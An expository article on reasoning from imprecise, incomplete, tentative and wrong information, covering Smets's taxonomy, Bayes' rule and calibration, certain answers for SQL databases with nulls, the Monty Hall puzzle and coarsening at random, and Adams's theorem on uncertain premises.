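# Reasoning from incomplete, imprecise and wrong information

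## Incomplete, imprecise, tentative and wrong information

People and machines usually have to reason from information that is incomplete, imprecise, tentative or wrong. Researchers in logic, probability theory, philosophy and artificial intelligence study how they should do it. These are different kinds of shortcomings, and a method that handles one can fail badly on another.

Philippe Smets (1999), in *Theories of Uncertainty*, distinguishes the main kinds of imperfect information with an example about a man named John. One speaker is sure that John has at least two children, which is imprecise but certain. Another thinks John has three but is not sure, which is precise but uncertain. If a third speaker is sure that John has three children when he has two, the claim is precise and certain but false.

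### What information does to the possibility set

The possibility set contains all the answers under consideration, exactly one of which is true. For the question of how many children John has, it contains 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. The members can also be dates, places or whole descriptions of a situation. Smets calls this set the frame of discernment and assumes that one member matches the actual world, though the reasoner cannot tell which.

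Information rules out possibilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Information* (2014) illustrates this with a waiter who brings an espresso and a soda to a table for two. Once one customer claims the soda, the waiter can give the other the espresso without asking, because only one of the two arrangements remains.

A possibility set always lists candidates, but sets can mislead because people also use them to describe things precisely. The set {Anne, Mary} might list a woman's two sisters, or it might list the two candidates for being her only sister. Couso and Dubois (2014), in *Statistical reasoning with set-valued information*, distinguish the first reading, a precise description of a family, from the second, a record of what somebody does not know.

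*Imprecise information* rules out some possible values but leaves more than one. It is correct if the true value is among those left. For example, if the question is how many children John has, "at least two" rules out 0 and 1, and it is correct whether he has two children or six.

*Incomplete information* leaves out something that the reasoner needs to settle the question, so more than one answer remains possible. This can happen because a statement is imprecise or because it is missing. For example, a file that records John's address and occupation but nothing about his family doesn't rule out any number of children, though everything in it may be exact and true.

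*Wrong information* rules out the true answer. Imprecise information can also be wrong. If John has two children, "at least three" is as wrong as "exactly three". Further information cannot restore the true answer, because it can only rule out more answers. Smets describes two sources on Alex's age, one giving 41 to 49 and the other 45 to 52. A reasoner who trusts both concludes that Alex is 45 to 49. If Alex is actually 43, the second source is wrong, and the combined range is false as well as narrower than either report, but nothing in the arithmetic shows the error. The reasoner can tell that something is wrong only when the two reports have no possible answer in common.

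A *tentative premise* excludes members provisionally. The reasoner works with the remaining members and restores the excluded ones if the premise fails. Baroni, Guida and Mussi (1998), in *From Ignorance to Uncertainty*, give the standard example. Told that Tom is a bird, most people assume that he flies, and they withdraw that conclusion when they learn that he is a penguin. Logicians draw the same contrast between "hard" information, which is true and never revised, and "soft" information, which may be false and stays open to revision. A premise can be true and exact and still be tentative, because the reasoner treats it as open to revision.

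### Precision, certainty and truth

The John example yields more combinations than Smets spelled out. Suppose again that John has exactly two children.

| Claim | Precise | Speaker certain | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| "At least two, I am sure" | no | yes | yes |
| "Two, I think" | yes | no | yes |
| "Three, I think" | yes | no | no |
| "Three, I am sure" | yes | yes | no |
| "At least three, I am sure" | no | yes | no |

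The columns vary independently because they concern different things. Smets treats imprecision as essentially a property of the data and uncertainty as a property of the agent who receives them. Truth depends on how many children John has. Smets ties this to the distinction between belief and knowledge, in which a person who is certain of a claim believes it but knows it only if it is true. The speaker who is sure of "three" is sincere but does not know how many children John has.

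Whether information is precise enough also depends on the question. In Smets's example, knowing that a woman named Sue was born in 1914 is enough to work out the age she reaches in a given calendar year, but not when her next birthday falls. Similarly, "John's wife is Joan or Ann" is precise enough for a host who is inviting married people, but not for one who wants to seat John's wife at his right hand. Information is precise enough when all the possibilities it leaves open give the same answer to the question. Sue's birth year leaves 365 possible birthdays, and they all give the same age. How an agent should choose its level of detail is a separate problem.

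### Why precision costs certainty

Confidence is how strongly an agent holds a claim to be true, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard model of it is probability. Suppose an acquaintance of John's puts 0.1 on his having no child or one, 0.4 on two, 0.3 on three and 0.2 on four or more. Her confidence in "exactly three" is 0.3, in "two or three" 0.7, and in "at least two" 0.9. She cannot lose by widening the claim in this way, because every case in which John has three children is also a case in which he has at least two. In general, if A implies B, then

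P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) ≥ P(A),

since the added term is never negative.

The result also holds outside probability theory. Dubois, in *Positioning belief functions among uncertainty theories*, includes it in the definition of a confidence measure, which gives an impossible claim 0, a certain claim 1, and no claim less than another claim that implies it. Several alternatives to probability keep this last rule but drop the rule that the confidences of mutually exclusive claims add up.

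Philosophers of science knew about the trade-off between precision and certainty much earlier. The physicist Pierre Duhem wrote in 1906 of a "teeter-totter of balance between precision and certainty", which Rescher named Duhem's Law in *Epistemetrics*. In Rescher's example, an observer estimates a tree's height at around 25 feet. He is quite sure that it is 25 feet give or take 5, is virtually certain of 25 give or take 10, and would stake his life on its being between one inch and 100 yards. Rescher then writes the law as a formula in which security times detail never exceeds a constant. The formula goes further than the proof above, which shows the direction of the trade-off but not its size. The proof also applies only when one claim implies the other. It doesn't cover a pair such as "John has at least ten children" and "John has two", where the first claim is less precise but also much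 less probable. And it compares claims on the same evidence, whereas measuring the tree with a tape adds evidence and can increase both precision and certainty.

Widening a false claim can even make it true. In another of Rescher's cases, a man believes that Smith bought a table, and so believes that Smith bought some furniture. Smith actually bought a chair, so the belief about furniture is still true. Truth of this kind is easy to achieve, though. Rescher points out that "more than ten and less than ten billion" correctly answers the question of how many people live in Shanghai.

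In 1952 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap formalized this trade-off between content and probability. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) explains, they identified a sentence's content with the set of possible worlds it excludes, and measured it as 1 minus the sentence's probability. They assumed that all worlds were equally probable. With the acquaintance's probabilities instead, "exactly three" has a content of 0.7 and "at least two" only 0.1. The measure does not depend on whether the actual world is among those excluded, and a contradiction gets the highest score because it excludes every world.

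The philosopher Luciano Floridi found that result unacceptable and proposed that only true content counts as information. Others disagree. *Semantic Conceptions of Information* gives the example of a caterer for an event that exactly 200 people will attend. "201 people" is false and "between 100 and 200 people" is true, yet the false figure is more informative on any natural understanding of the word. *Information and Veridicality* (2022) rejects Floridi's thesis as false if information is to help explain human cognition, and Coghill (2025), in *Towards a Measure Theory of Semantic Information*, argues that Floridi's theory does not remove the paradox. The broader usage, which includes false content, is more convenient for a theory of reasoning because an agent has to decide what to do with a report before it can tell whether the report is true.

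### Vagueness, ambiguity and randomness

"At least two" is imprecise, but any given number of children either fits it or does not, and counting John's children would settle how many he has. "Tall" has no sharp boundary. Whether a man of 180 centimetres counts as tall has no absolute answer, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes, and measuring him again will not produce one. Philosophers reserve the word *vagueness* for such borderline cases. Vagueness differs from *ambiguity*, in which a word such as "bank" has several meanings and a speaker can clear up the confusion by saying which one she intends.

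Dubois, Esteva and colleagues, in *An information-based discussion of borderline cases in categorization*, credit the philosopher Max Black with separating vagueness from ambiguity and generality in 1937. In Black's terms, "at least two" is general but not vague. Usage in computing is less consistent. Smets, who follows Lotfi Zadeh, the inventor of fuzzy sets, calls an appointment for "4 or 5 p.m." vague and one for "about 5 p.m." fuzzy, whereas a philosopher would call the second one vague. The Open Encyclopedia classes the vagueness of words as a form of ambiguity. Whatever the label, a statement of degree does not in itself imply doubt, since someone who knows John's height to the millimetre may still say that he is fairly tall.

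Ignorance also differs from randomness. Dubois contrasts the daily rainfall in Siena with the birth date of the president of Brazil. Rainfall varies, and one can count from records how often each amount occurs. The birth date is a constant that some people know and many others could place within a rough interval. Statistics on the birth dates of other presidents would not help them much.

A single probability can hide whether it is based on knowledge or ignorance. Naderian (2022), in *Situation Theory and Channel theory as a Unified Framework for Imperfect Information*, considers two coins, one known to be fair and one about which nothing is known. Reasoners commonly assign 1/2 to heads in both cases, for the fair coin because they know its tendency and for the other because they have no reason to favour either side. Twenty heads in a row should greatly change the probability for the unknown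 coin but hardly change it for the fair one.

### Rival ways of sorting the faults

Smets sorts imperfect data by how many possible worlds satisfy them. If several do, the data are imprecise. If the agent also has opinions about which of those worlds is the actual one, the agent faces uncertainty. Dubois, in *Representing uncertainty*, sorts them by whether the imperfection comes from randomness, a lack of information, or too much information from conflicting sources.

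Baroni and colleagues look at where knowledge is missing in a single step of reasoning. The step applies a general rule, such as "winged birds fly", to an individual, Tom.

- Ignorance about the individual: nobody has said whether Tom is a bird, or whether he has wings.
- Ignorance about the premise: the rule has exceptions that no one can list in full, among them penguins, ostriches and caged birds.
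- Ignorance about the relation: the rule itself may be unfounded. Doctors credit a drug with recoveries that turn out to be a placebo effect.
- Ignorance about the consequence: the rule holds, but something else follows too, such as a side effect of the drug that nobody has noticed yet.

This scheme is useful in practice because it distinguishes discoveries by how much they force a reasoner to retract. Someone who learns that Tom is a penguin gives up a conclusion about Tom, while someone who learns of the placebo effect gives up every conclusion drawn from the rule about that drug. Discovering an unknown side effect adds information but does not by itself force a retraction.

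The schemes differ on randomness. Baroni and colleagues attribute all uncertainty to ignorance, and hold that complete knowledge would make every conclusion certain. Dubois treats randomness as a separate category. Smets reports that objective chance is contested; the statistician Bruno de Finetti denied it altogether. Dubois's division is more useful even if de Finetti was right, because it separates uncertainty that inquiry can remove, such as doubt about a birth date that a birth certificate would settle, from uncertainty that remains, such as whether it will rain tomorrow, even after a century of rainfall records.

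They also differ over conflict. Smets defines inconsistent data as data that no possible world satisfies, but does not pursue the problem. Dubois lists conflict alongside the other two origins. Baroni and colleagues score the evidence for a claim and the evidence against it separately, so total ignorance is (0, 0) and total contradiction is (1, 1).

Dubois and Smets differ on how imprecision relates to uncertainty. Dubois counts lack of information as one source of uncertainty among others. Smets considered treating imprecision as a special case of uncertainty but decided against it, because probability theory has no good way to express only that the answer lies in a certain set. It requires distributing weights over the set's members, and an even distribution changes when the same possibilities are divided more finely.

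Naderian lists eight imperfections, reserving "incompleteness" for the limits of a reasoner's powers of deduction and listing "incomplete data" separately. The vocabulary is therefore far from settled. A more serious gap is that none of these schemes has a heading for the plain false statement, though the unfounded rule of Baroni and colleagues comes nearest. The omission is understandable, because the schemes mostly classify faults that a reasoner can notice, and she cannot tell a lone false statement from a true one. An agent can thus handle imprecision and uncertainty correctly and still have no protection against wrong information, unless it also allows for doubt about its sources.

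### Confidence, Bayes' rule and calibration

De Finetti defined an agent's confidence in a claim as the price at which it would either buy or sell a ticket that pays one euro if the claim is true. At a confidence of 0.7, that price is 0.70 euros. The prices for all the claims in a possibility set must add up to one euro. If they added up to more, an agent who bought every ticket would lose money whatever happened, and if they added up to less, an agent who sold every ticket would.

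*Bayes' rule* governs how confidence should change with evidence. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E).

Suppose John's acquaintance now learns for certain that he has at least two children. Her probability for "none or one" falls from 0.1 to 0, and she divides the other probabilities by 0.9, which raises "exactly three" from 0.3 to 0.33. She then sees three children's bicycles in his hall, which she considers four times as likely if he has three children as if he has any other number still possible. She multiplies the probability of three by four and rescales so that the total is 1, which gives about 0.67 for three, 0.22 for two and 0.11 for four or more.

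Bayes' rule cannot correct wrong information that was accepted as certain, because a possibility with a confidence of 0 stays at 0 whatever it is multiplied by. If the acquaintance had accepted "at least three" as certain when John has two, no number of later observations could have led her back to the truth, but they could have if she had given it a confidence of 0.95.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the share of claims that prove true. When a well-calibrated agent makes claims with a confidence of 0.7, about 70% of them are true. Measuring calibration requires many claims, because one false claim made at 0.7 proves very little. Calibration also doesn't measure precision. A forecaster who estimated every city's population as between ten and ten billion, with a confidence of 1, would be perfectly calibrated.

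## What follows from information that is imprecise but correct

If every statement an agent receives is true, however imprecise, the agent can reason in two steps. It keeps the possibilities that fit all the statements, then accepts whatever holds in every one of those possibilities.

If the statements leave open the sets of possibilities A₁, A₂, … Aₙ, the agent keeps their intersection, A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ. A claim that holds in all the remaining possibilities follows from the statements, one that holds in none of them is false, and one that holds in only some is undecided.

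Suppose both reports on Alex's age in Smets's example, 41 to 49 and 45 to 52, are true. Then Alex is 45 to 49, so he is in his late forties, which neither report establishes alone. He is certainly not 50, but the reports don't settle whether he is at least 47.

Intersecting the sets of answers that true statements allow never removes the true answer, because every set contains it. The order of the statements makes no difference, hearing the same one twice adds nothing, and a further true statement never overturns a conclusion. These guarantees no longer hold if a statement is wrong, since the intersection may then be empty or contain only wrong answers.

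The procedure is simple to state but can be impossible to carry out literally. Grünwald and Halpern (2003), in *Updating Probabilities*, imagine a computer that receives true statements about which of 100 people have a disease, such as "at least 7 people have it". There are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of sick and healthy people, far too many to list. The computer could store the statements instead, but there may be too many, and working out which combinations they jointly allow may be hard.

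### Calculating with ranges

The same method works for arithmetic. Suppose that Alex has a sister who is 3 to 5 years younger than he is. Her age is lowest if he is 45 and the gap is 5 years, which makes her 40, and highest if he is 49 and the gap is 3 years, which makes her 46. In general, if x lies between a and b, and y lies between c and d, then

x + y lies between a + c and b + d, and
x − y lies between a − d and b − c.

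An agent that used midpoints would put Alex at 47, the gap at 4 and the sister at 43. That last figure is precise, but the reports are no better evidence for it than for 41 or 45.

Careless interval arithmetic can lose information. Suppose the agent keeps only the two age ranges, 45 to 49 for Alex and 40 to 46 for his sister, and later subtracts one from the other to recover the age gap. It gets −1 to 9 years, which allows the sister to be older than Alex. This range is correct, because it contains the true gap, but it is much wider than the 3 to 5 years the agent started with. The subtraction includes impossible pairs of ages, such as 45 for Alex and 46 for his sister, who is at most 42 if he is 45. The agent can avoid the loss by storing the possible pairs of ages instead of a separate range for each person.

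### Certain answers in databases

Databases with blank entries raise the same problem on a larger scale. Programmers call a blank entry a *null* and usually query these databases in a language called SQL. Each way of filling in the blanks gives one possible state of affairs. The *certain answers* to a query are those that are correct however the blanks are filled. Database theorists introduced this idea in the late 1970s.

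*Correctness of SQL Queries on Databases with Nulls* (Guagliardo and Libkin, 2017) illustrates the idea with a bookshop. Its files list three orders, two customers and two payments. John paid for order 1 and Mary paid for order 2. Suppose the order number in Mary's payment goes missing.

| Query | Answer with complete data | SQL's answer with the blank | Certain answers with the blank |
|---|---|---|---|
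| Orders without a payment | order 3 | none | none |
| Customers without a paid order | none | Mary | none |
| Customers who paid for order 2 or for an order other than 2 | John, Mary | John | John, Mary |

No particular order is certain to be unpaid, so SQL is right to return nothing for the first query. But at least one order must be unpaid, because two payments cannot cover three orders, and a list of order numbers cannot express this. *Coping with Incomplete Data* (Console, Guagliardo and colleagues, 2020) therefore distinguishes certain knowledge, which is everything true of the answer in every possible state of affairs, from the certain answer that a system returns, which may capture only part of that knowledge.

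The second query goes wrong because a comparison in SQL can be true, false or unknown, and comparing anything with a null gives "unknown". To decide whether Mary belongs on the list, SQL looks for an order that matches her payment. The comparison is unknown for all three orders. SQL keeps only matches that are true, in effect treating "unknown" as "false", so it finds none. The query lists customers for whom no match exists, and this negation puts Mary on the list, although the files show that she paid for something.

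In the third query, SQL misses an answer that it should return. The order Mary paid for either was order 2 or was not. But SQL evaluates the two halves separately, gets "unknown" for each, and combines them into another "unknown". Checking each possible order number instead would have shown that the condition holds for all of them.

### Open and closed worlds

A database marks some gaps with blanks, but it may also lack whole entries, and the reader has to decide what a missing entry means. Under the *closed-world assumption*, anything without a record is false, and only the blanks are unknown. Under the *open-world assumption*, the recorded facts are true but there may be others. Console and colleagues define the possible states of affairs in a closed world as the complete databases that result from filling in the blanks. In an open world, they also include every complete database that adds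 facts to one of these.

The choice between a closed and an open world matters even for a database with no blanks. The bookshop's complete files contain no payment for order 3. In a closed world, the order is therefore unpaid. In an open world, somebody may have paid for it without the shop recording the payment, so whether it is unpaid is undecided. Such records alone can never establish that a payment is absent in an open world; that requires a further statement that the list of payments is complete.

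The correct assumption depends on how people compiled the records. An airline's list of the passengers on board is close to a closed world, because the crew counts everyone. A doctor's list of a patient's allergies is open, because nobody has tested the patient for everything. A reader who takes "no penicillin allergy on record" to mean "not allergic to penicillin" adds a claim that the list does not contain. If the patient is allergic, the reader has drawn a false and dangerous conclusion from a true but incomplete record. A clerk makes the same mistake by entering "0" when John's file doesn't mention children.

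The difference also affects how hard it is to compute certain answers. *Incomplete Information* (2018), a set of lecture slides, explains that in an open world the general problem is undecidable, so no program can solve every case. In a closed world a program can solve it, but probably not quickly. The proof turns a map-colouring puzzle into a database with one blank for each region, so that filling in the blanks means choosing colours. A fast general method for finding certain answers could therefore also quickly decide whether three colours are enough for any given map, and computer scientists doubt that a fast way to do this exists. SQL's designers put speed first, and its standard evaluation is provably too simple to find exactly the certain answers to every query.

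### How often SQL gives unsupported answers

Guagliardo and Libkin tested whether this causes problems in realistic queries. They used TPC-H, a standard benchmark that models a business with customers, orders and suppliers. Queries without negation don't return such false answers in SQL, so they chose queries with negation, some from the benchmark and others adapted from a textbook. One of these queries is meant to find orders that came entirely from a given supplier.

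They then deleted values at random from the columns that may contain blanks, at rates from 0.5% to 10%. For each rate they generated 100 databases and ran each query five times on every database, with different search terms each time. Because certain answers are hard to compute, they used databases about a thousandth of the benchmark's usual minimum size and wrote a special program for each query to catch wrong answers. These programs caught only some of the errors, so the measured error rates are minimums.

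Every query returned some answers that were not certain, even when only 0.5% of the values were missing. For the worst queries, nearly all the answers were not certain, even with few missing values. The other queries had lower measured error rates, but their true rates may be higher.

A query for customers with a healthy balance who have never placed an order shows how the rate can get so high. If a single order has no customer number, it could belong to any of these customers, so none of them is certain to belong in the result, and every name SQL returns counts as an error. But if SQL lists a thousand customers and only one order lacks a customer number, at most one of the thousand is there by mistake. A rate near 100% therefore means that nearly all the answers lacked sufficient grounds, not that nearly all of them were false.

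Guagliardo and Libkin also tested a repair, which rewrites a query so that a blank counts as a possible match wherever the query contains a negation. A customer then appears on the list only if no order could be hers. The rewritten queries return only certain answers. In the tests they kept every certain answer that SQL had found, although in artificial examples they can lose all of them. For most of these queries, speed is a poor reason to accept unsupported answers. Half ran less than 4% slower, and another ran more than a thousand times faster because the rewritten version could quickly establish that the correct answer was empty. The worst case ran at half speed on a one-gigabyte database and at a quarter of the speed on ten gigabytes.

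Users may not want only certain answers. In *Troubles with Nulls, Views from the Users*, Toussaint, Guagliardo and colleagues (2022) surveyed 175 people, about three quarters of them practitioners. More than 80% encountered nulls often or regularly, and many disliked SQL's answers to queries that involve negation or totals. Some wanted longer lists that included possible answers, some wanted shorter lists with firmer guarantees, and others just wanted a warning. Nearly all accepted that a null can mark a value that does not apply, such as the name of an unmarried man's wife, and most thought that it can also stand for an unknown value. A program that treats a null meaning "has no wife" as an unknown value will wrongly treat a complete answer as uncertain. The survey's percentages are rough because the respondents were volunteers and only 94 finished it.

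### What confidence an undecided claim deserves

An agent often has to act on undecided claims. The two reports on Alex's age leave open whether he is at least 47, and by themselves they do not determine how confident an agent should be that he is. Background knowledge can help. If the agent knows that Alex works at a certain firm, and that a quarter of the firm's staff aged 45 to 49 are at least 47, then 0.25 is a reasonable confidence.

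The traditional advice for an agent with no such knowledge is to use the *principle of indifference*, which gives possibilities equal probabilities when there is no reason to prefer any of them. Each of the five possible ages then gets probability 1/5. Three of them are 47 or more, so the probability that Alex is at least 47 is 3/5.

The answer depends on how the agent divides the possibilities, even though it knows the same things about Alex each time. If it lists them as "45 or 46" and "47 to 49", the probability becomes 1/2. If it lists them as "under 47", "47", "48" and "49", the probability becomes 3/4.

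The agent cannot always choose a probability by using the finest division available, because some questions have no finest division. The method seems to work for Alex, since dividing each year into twelve months gives 3/5 again. But suppose that a driver covered 100 kilometres in between one and two hours, and the question is whether she took less than an hour and a half. Spreading the probability evenly over the possible times gives 1/2. Her average speed was between 50 and 100 kilometres an hour, and she took less than an hour and a half if it was above 66⅔. Spreading the probability evenly over the possible speeds therefore gives (100 − 66⅔)/50, or 2/3. Each time corresponds to exactly one speed, so neither description is finer than the other.

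Smets calls the principle "a very dangerous tool" and writes that very few people still defend it. He accepts that it works for dice and cards, where one can appeal to symmetry, and the best defence of the principle starts from that symmetry. If an agent could swap two possibilities without changing anything it knows, giving them unequal probabilities would favour one without evidence. The faces of an ordinary die meet this condition, but "45 or 46" and "47 to 49" do not, because the agent knows that the first covers two years and the second three. On this view, the changing answers come from applying the principle where its condition does not hold.

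Equal probabilities also have the best worst case. An agent that gives each of Alex's five possible ages a probability of 1/5 is sure to have given the true age 1/5. Any other assignment gives some age less than 1/5, and that age might be the true one.

This is a good defence of an equal split for dice, and a fair one for Alex's age if the question is about whole years. It does not help with the driver, because nothing the agent knows favours an even spread over times or over speeds, and the worst-case argument applies only after someone has chosen how to divide the possibilities. In such cases an equal split is just a convention, and an agent that reports 1/2 should add that the figure does not come from evidence about the journey. Some theorists would report a range of probabilities instead.

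### How a true report can mislead

Even with uncontroversial starting probabilities, an agent can draw the wrong conclusion from a true report. The best-known example is the *Monty Hall puzzle*. On a game show, a car is behind one of three doors and a goat is behind each of the others. The contestant picks door 1. The host knows where the car is and always opens one of the other two doors to reveal a goat. This time he opens door 3. Should the contestant switch to door 2?

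Each door had a 1/3 chance of hiding the car at the start. If the contestant considers only that the car is not behind door 3, she gives doors 1 and 2 a probability of 1/2 each and sees no reason to switch. To get the right answer, she also has to consider how likely the host was to open door 3 if the car is behind door 1, and how likely if it is behind door 2. Suppose he chooses at random when both of the other doors hide goats.

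| Car behind | Probability at the start | Probability that the host opens door 3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| door 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| door 2 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| door 3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 1/2. Dividing each by that total gives 1/3 for door 1 and 2/3 for door 2, so she should switch.

The contestant who answered 1/2 believed nothing false about the doors, but she left out part of what she had learned. She took into account that the car was not behind door 3, but not that a host who avoids both her door and the car had chosen to open that one. Grünwald and Halpern call her method *naive conditioning* because its set of possibilities contains only the places where the car might be. The correct calculation uses a larger set, in which each possibility combines a place for the car with an action the host might take.

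The same mistake can occur with an ordinary imprecise statement. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) has an example in which somebody rolls a die and reports either "1 to 4" or "3 to 6". If the result is 3 or 4, both reports are true and he picks one at random. If the die is fair and he reports "1 to 4", naive conditioning gives "3 or 4" a probability of 1/2. The correct probability is 1/3, because he always makes this report after a 1 or a 2 but only half the time after a 3 or a 4.

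Another puzzle makes the error easier to see. Two of three prisoners, *a*, *b* and *c*, will be executed. Prisoner *a* asks the jailer to name one of the others who will die. Naive conditioning lowers *a*'s probability of execution from 2/3 to 1/2 whether the jailer names *b* or *c*. Since *a* already knows that the jailer will name one of them, by this reasoning he could have lowered the probability without asking.

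### When naive conditioning is safe

Statisticians call the condition that makes naive conditioning correct *coarsening at random*. A report "coarsens" the truth by replacing one exact answer with a set that contains it. The coarsening is "at random" if the probability of receiving the report is the same for every possibility it leaves open. Bayes' rule then multiplies the probabilities of those possibilities by the same number, so their ratios stay the same, and the agent can drop the excluded possibilities and rescale the rest.

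Grünwald and Halpern, who also assume that every report is true, investigated how often the condition holds. They found that it is guaranteed only when no two possible reports overlap. Suppose the contestant had asked, "Is the car behind door 3?", and the host had truthfully said no. The possible answers would have amounted to "door 3" and "door 1 or 2", which have no door in common, so 1/2 would have been correct. In the actual game, the host's possible reports amount to "door 1 or 2" and "door 1 or 3", which overlap at door 1.

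They proved that when two reports overlap and both might occur, the condition fails for at least one of them unless the overlap is certain to contain the truth or certain not to. The Monty Hall case shows why. The host must open door 3 if the car is behind door 2, so for the condition to hold when he opens door 3, he must also open it whenever the car is behind door 1. But then he opens door 2 only when the car is behind door 3, and a contestant who sees him open door 2 and gives door 1 a probability of 1/2 is wrong, because that probability is 0. No way of choosing between the doors makes naive conditioning right after both reports. *Safe Probability* (2016) concludes that an agent can tell from the overlap alone that the naive method is unsafe, without knowing the host's habits.

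Overlapping reports can still be harmless if more reports are possible. Suppose a different host picks one of the three doors at random, picks again if the car is behind it, and otherwise opens it, even if it is the contestant's own. He is equally likely to open door 3 whether the car is behind door 1 or door 2, with probability 1/2 in each case. The condition therefore holds, and if he opens door 3, the contestant is right to give each of the other doors 1/2. She sees the same thing as in the original game, an open door 3 with a goat behind it, but the correct answer is different. Grünwald and Halpern proved that every case of coarsening at random can arise from a procedure like this host's. The source picks a question without regard to the truth, then either answers it correctly or discards the answer and starts again. The overall chance of starting again must be the same whatever the truth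 is.

Medical trials show why the condition matters in practice. Suppose researchers measure patients' blood pressure before and after a course of treatment, and some patients drop out. The researchers have exact results for those who stay. For those who leave, they know only that the result is one of the possible values, which is true but uninformative. Ignoring the dropouts is safe if patients with good and bad results are equally likely to leave. If patients leave more often when the drug doesn't help them, the drug will look better than it is. Grünwald and Halpern mention a real study in which physicians judged that the treatment's effect on dropouts was very different from its effect on those who stayed. They also cite a proof by Gill, van der Laan and Robins that the incomplete data alone can never show that the condition fails, so researchers need outside evidence, such as the reasons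 patients gave for leaving.

An agent that does not know how its source chooses what to reveal can still reason about it. *Robust Probability Updating* proposes update rules for that situation, and Grünwald and Halpern suggest that ignoring the extra information often works better than naive conditioning. In the original game, let q be the probability that the host opens door 3 when the car is behind door 1. After he opens door 3, the probability that the car is behind door 1 is q/(1 + q). This is 1/3 for a host who chooses at random, 0 for one who opens door 3 only when he must, and 1/2 for one who opens it whenever he can. Because the probability never exceeds 1/2, switching is never the worse choice, even if the contestant has no idea which host she faces.

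## How confidence passes from tentative premises to a conclusion

The conclusion of a valid argument must be true if all the premises are, but people are seldom certain of their premises. Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, describes a student who reads on a notice board that either Dullard or Bright will give the week's logic lecture. He then meets Bright hurrying to an appointment elsewhere, and infers that Dullard will lecture. His argument is valid, but the notice may be wrong and Bright may be lying. How confident should he be in the conclusion?

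### Adams's theorem

The philosopher Ernest Adams recognized that logic puts a limit on how far confidence can fall. Call 1 minus a claim's probability its improbability. *Adams's theorem* states that the improbability of a valid argument's conclusion is at most the sum of the improbabilities of its premises. If the premises A₁, …, Aₙ together imply C, then

1 − P(C) ≤ (1 − P(A₁)) + … + (1 − P(Aₙ)).

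C can be false only if at least one premise is false, so the probability that C is false is at most the probability that at least one premise is false. That probability is at most the sum of the premises' separate probabilities of being false, because the sum counts every case with a false premise at least once. If the student puts 0.99 on each of his two premises, he should therefore put at least 0.98 on his conclusion. Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, cite proofs of this bound from 1965 and 1966 and add that probability theorists apparently knew it well.

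Edgington illustrates the theorem with a matchbox of length 1 and two matches of lengths 0.9 and 0.8. The box stands for all the possibilities, and each match covers the possibilities in which one of the premises is true. If both matches lie lengthwise in the box, they overlap by at least 0.7 and at most 0.8. The probability that both premises are true is therefore also between 0.7 and 0.8.

The theorem applies only to valid arguments. If the probability is 0.9 that Mary will get a higher mark than John and 0.8 that John will get a higher mark than Sue, then the probability that Mary will get a higher mark than Sue is at least 0.7. But if Mary will probably beat John at tennis and John will probably beat Sue, it doesn't follow that Mary will probably beat Sue, because Sue may be the one player Mary cannot beat.

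Small doubts about many premises can add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If an argument has ten premises, each with a probability of 0.95, their improbabilities sum to 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, so the theorem guarantees only that the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.5. The probability that all ten premises are true depends on how they are related. It is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, if they are independent, meaning that the truth of some makes no difference to the probability of the others. It is 0.5 if no two are ever false together, and 0.95 if all ten are false in the same 5% of cases. With twenty such premises, the improbabilities sum to 1, so the theorem no longer guarantees the conclusion a probability above zero.

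### Why the conclusion may be more probable than the premises together

A conclusion can be true even if a premise is false. Its probability therefore has two parts:

P(C) = P(all premises true) + P(C true and some premise false).

For the student, the second part is zero, assuming that two lecturers never share a lecture, because Dullard will not be lecturing if either premise is false. *Uncertain Inferences and Uncertain Conclusions* (Kyburg, 2013) gives an example where the second part can be large. The probability of rain tomorrow is between 0.2 and 0.3, and rain is certain to make the ground wet. The probability of wet ground is then between 0.2 and 1, since something else may wet it. A low guarantee is therefore not evidence that the conclusion is false.

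The guarantee also improves when an argument can do without some of its premises. Suppose a traveller is 0.9 confident that her train will run, 0.8 confident that Ann will be at the station and 0.8 confident that Ben will. She concludes that the train will run and at least one friend will be there. The three improbabilities add up to 0.5, which overstates the risk because either friend is enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) sets out a refinement of the theorem that gives each premise a weight. An essential premise has weight 1, an irrelevant one has weight 0, and each of two interchangeable premises has weight 1/2. The improbability of the traveller's conclusion is then at most 0.1 + (1/2 × 0.2) + (1/2 × 0.2) = 0.3.

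Adams and Levine apply the same idea to a telephone survey in which 1,000 people each report being a Democrat, and each report has a 0.02 chance of being false. The theorem gives no guarantee that all 1,000 are Democrats, but there is a probability of at least 0.8 that more than 900 are. On average 20 reports are false, and 900 or fewer people are Democrats only if at least 100 reports are false. The probability of that is at most 0.2, because otherwise the average would be higher than 20.

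If the errors are independent, the claim about 900 Democrats is practically certain. Adams and Levine use the gap between what logic alone guarantees and what independence adds to measure how much an apparently deductive conclusion depends on an unstated assumption of independence. In their smallest example, three premises each have a probability of 0.9, and the conclusion is that at least two of them are true. The probability that this conclusion is false can be as high as 0.15, but it is only 0.028 if the premises are independent. They call an inference "deceptively deductive" if logic alone gives no useful guarantee of its conclusion but independence makes it safe.

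### Modus ponens with an uncertain rule

*Modus ponens* is the inference from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". Suppose an agent has confidence 0.9 in "A" and 0.8 in "if A then B". The range of possible confidence in "B" depends on what the 0.8 means.

Logicians often treat the rule "if A then B" as a *material conditional*, which is false only when A is true and B is false. If the rule has a probability of 0.8 and A has a probability of 0.9, then the probability that A is true and B is false is 0.2, and the probability that both are true is 0.7. In the remaining 0.1, A is false and B may be true or false, so the probability of B lies between 0.7 and 0.8.

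The 0.8 may instead be the probability of B given A. Then the probability that A and B are both true is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. B may again be true or false in the remaining 0.1, where A is false, so the probability of B lies between 0.72 and 0.82.

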